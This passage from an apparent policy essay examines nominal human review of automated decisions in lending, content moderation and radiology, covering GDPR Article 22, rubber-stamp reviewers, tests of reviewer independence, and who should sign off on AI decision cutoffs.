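A rule that applies only to "solely" automated decisions rewards companies for adding a person who changes nothing. Imagine a lender with 10,000 applications. Its software approves 6,000, refers 2,500 to underwriters and declines 1,500. To escape Article 22, the lender starts sending the 1,500 to underwriters too, with "decline" already filled in and 20 seconds for each one:

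| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without a person | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Applicants above the upper cutoff who get a loan | 0 | 15 |
| Extra underwriting time | – | about 8 hours |

The band is now much wider on paper, but only 15 of the 1,500 applicants have gained anything. The others may find it harder to demand a proper review because the lender says they have already had one. Proper reviews for all 1,500 would have cost $90,000, at $60 each. The lender has also put an underwriter's name on each refusal, creating a moral crumple zone in which the underwriter can be blamed for the classifier's decision.

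A platform can do the same with complaints. If it receives 100,000 a month and gives a moderator ten seconds for each, reviewing them takes about 280 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees. At two minutes each, it takes more than 3,300 hours and over 20 employees. A person reviews each complaint either way, but ten seconds is too short to read a user's explanation or watch a short video.

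Green cites guidance from European and British data protection authorities under which reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the system and must consider all the relevant information. If reviewers almost always agree with the system, the authorities may treat the decisions as solely automated.

The agreement rate is a useful warning but a poor test by itself. In the 10,000-case example, perfect reviewers would agree with the system on 285 of the 300 cases scored 0.95, so 95% agreement would be right. A company could also tell its reviewers to overturn one case in ten, which would lower the agreement rate and probably add mistakes. Green similarly argues that overrides prove little if most of them make decisions worse.

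Agreement is more informative when compared with what the same reviewers do on their own. The underwriters in the loan example approve 90% of applicants who will repay and 30% of those who will default, so they approve 75% of applicants with a 25% risk of default. A lender may reasonably hold such risky applicants to a stricter standard, but if its underwriters approve only 1% of them, it should have to explain why.

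An organization can also test its reviewers directly. To avoid harming real applicants, it could use closed cases with known outcomes, show half the reviewers a recommendation to approve and the other half a recommendation to decline, and compare how often each group approves. If the first group approves 95% of the cases and the second approves 5%, the recommendation determines nearly all the decisions.

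An auditor can also plant errors by adding cases with wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct before any decision takes effect. Very few are needed to reveal that reviewers are approving recommendations without checking them. If reviewers correct none of 20, the share they would correct overall is almost certainly below 14%. Some of the planted errors should be subtle, since reviewers might catch only the absurd ones.

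Passing these tests would show that reviewers think for themselves, but not that they improve the decisions. To show that, the organization also needs the reviewers' error rates, which it needs for setting the band too. A regulator checking a company's claims could ask for the test results and error rates, along with the median time per case. None of the laws described here specifically requires such tests.

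### Signing off a cutoff

Someone needs to approve the cutoff before an error happens. The American College of Radiology announced in *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) that its Council had approved guidance on using AI in imaging. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, asks every practice to set up a governance group that includes at least one physician. The group oversees how AI products are chosen, tested locally, monitored and retired. Its members should be impartial, so a product's developer would not help decide whether to use it.

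The practice should also agree on what counts as acceptable performance before it tests a product on its own data. Applying this to a cutoff would keep a hospital from seeing its results first and then deciding they were good enough. Under the text that went to the Council, practices and the physicians who use the AI are both responsible and liable for the care they provide. The parameter is professional guidance, and the College warns against treating it as a legal standard of care.

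Many hospitals are far from this arrangement. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain, most of whom worked in or around radiology departments. Some hospitals had committees that could block a product, some had committees that mostly asked for better paperwork, and some had no AI policy in force. Volunteers did much of the work. One American radiologist described realizing that a practice had five AI tools and was not really tracking the quality of any of them.

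Nearly all the participants thought that the clinician who uses the AI has final responsibility for the patient, but they disagreed on who should monitor the AI's performance over time. One British scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is". Ganesh and colleagues see a risk of moral crumple zones, because clinicians accept responsibility for software that they may not be able to check. Even participants who were confident that the clinician is responsible became less sure when they considered more autonomous AI. With rule-out, no clinician makes the decision, so final responsibility can't rest with the clinician who uses the AI.

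Most participants in the American half of the sample came from large teaching hospitals, and the researchers looked for people with experience in AI governance, so ordinary hospitals may well be less prepared.

A governance group is well placed to examine a cutoff, but the person who signs it should also control the budget for reviewers. Otherwise, a committee can approve a band that needs 2,700 reviews and a manager can later pay for only 1,000. The reviewers would then be blamed for rushing. In a hospital, the person who signs might be the medical director. For rule-out in breast screening, it should be the head of the regional or national program, which is also best placed to choose the cutoff. A lender's credit committee already approves its cutoffs, and a platform could name an executive for each policy area.

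The vendor should sign a different statement, confirming how its software performs at each cutoff and on which machines. If the software adjusts its own cutoff, as Vara's monitoring system apparently does, the program should approve the range of cutoffs it may use. Any cutoff outside that range would need a new signature.

The document should give the expected mistakes as counts. At a cutoff of 0.05, for example, Mirai would clear about 49 cancers in 114,229 exams, including 30 that radiologists would otherwise have caught. The document should also record how much time reviewers have per case, who watches for drift and who can switch the system off. If the hospital later halves the reading time or replaces its scanners, the approval should lapse until someone signs again. Radiologists would still be responsible for careless readings, while the person who signed would be responsible for the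 49 cancers the system cleared and for how much time radiologists had to find the rest.
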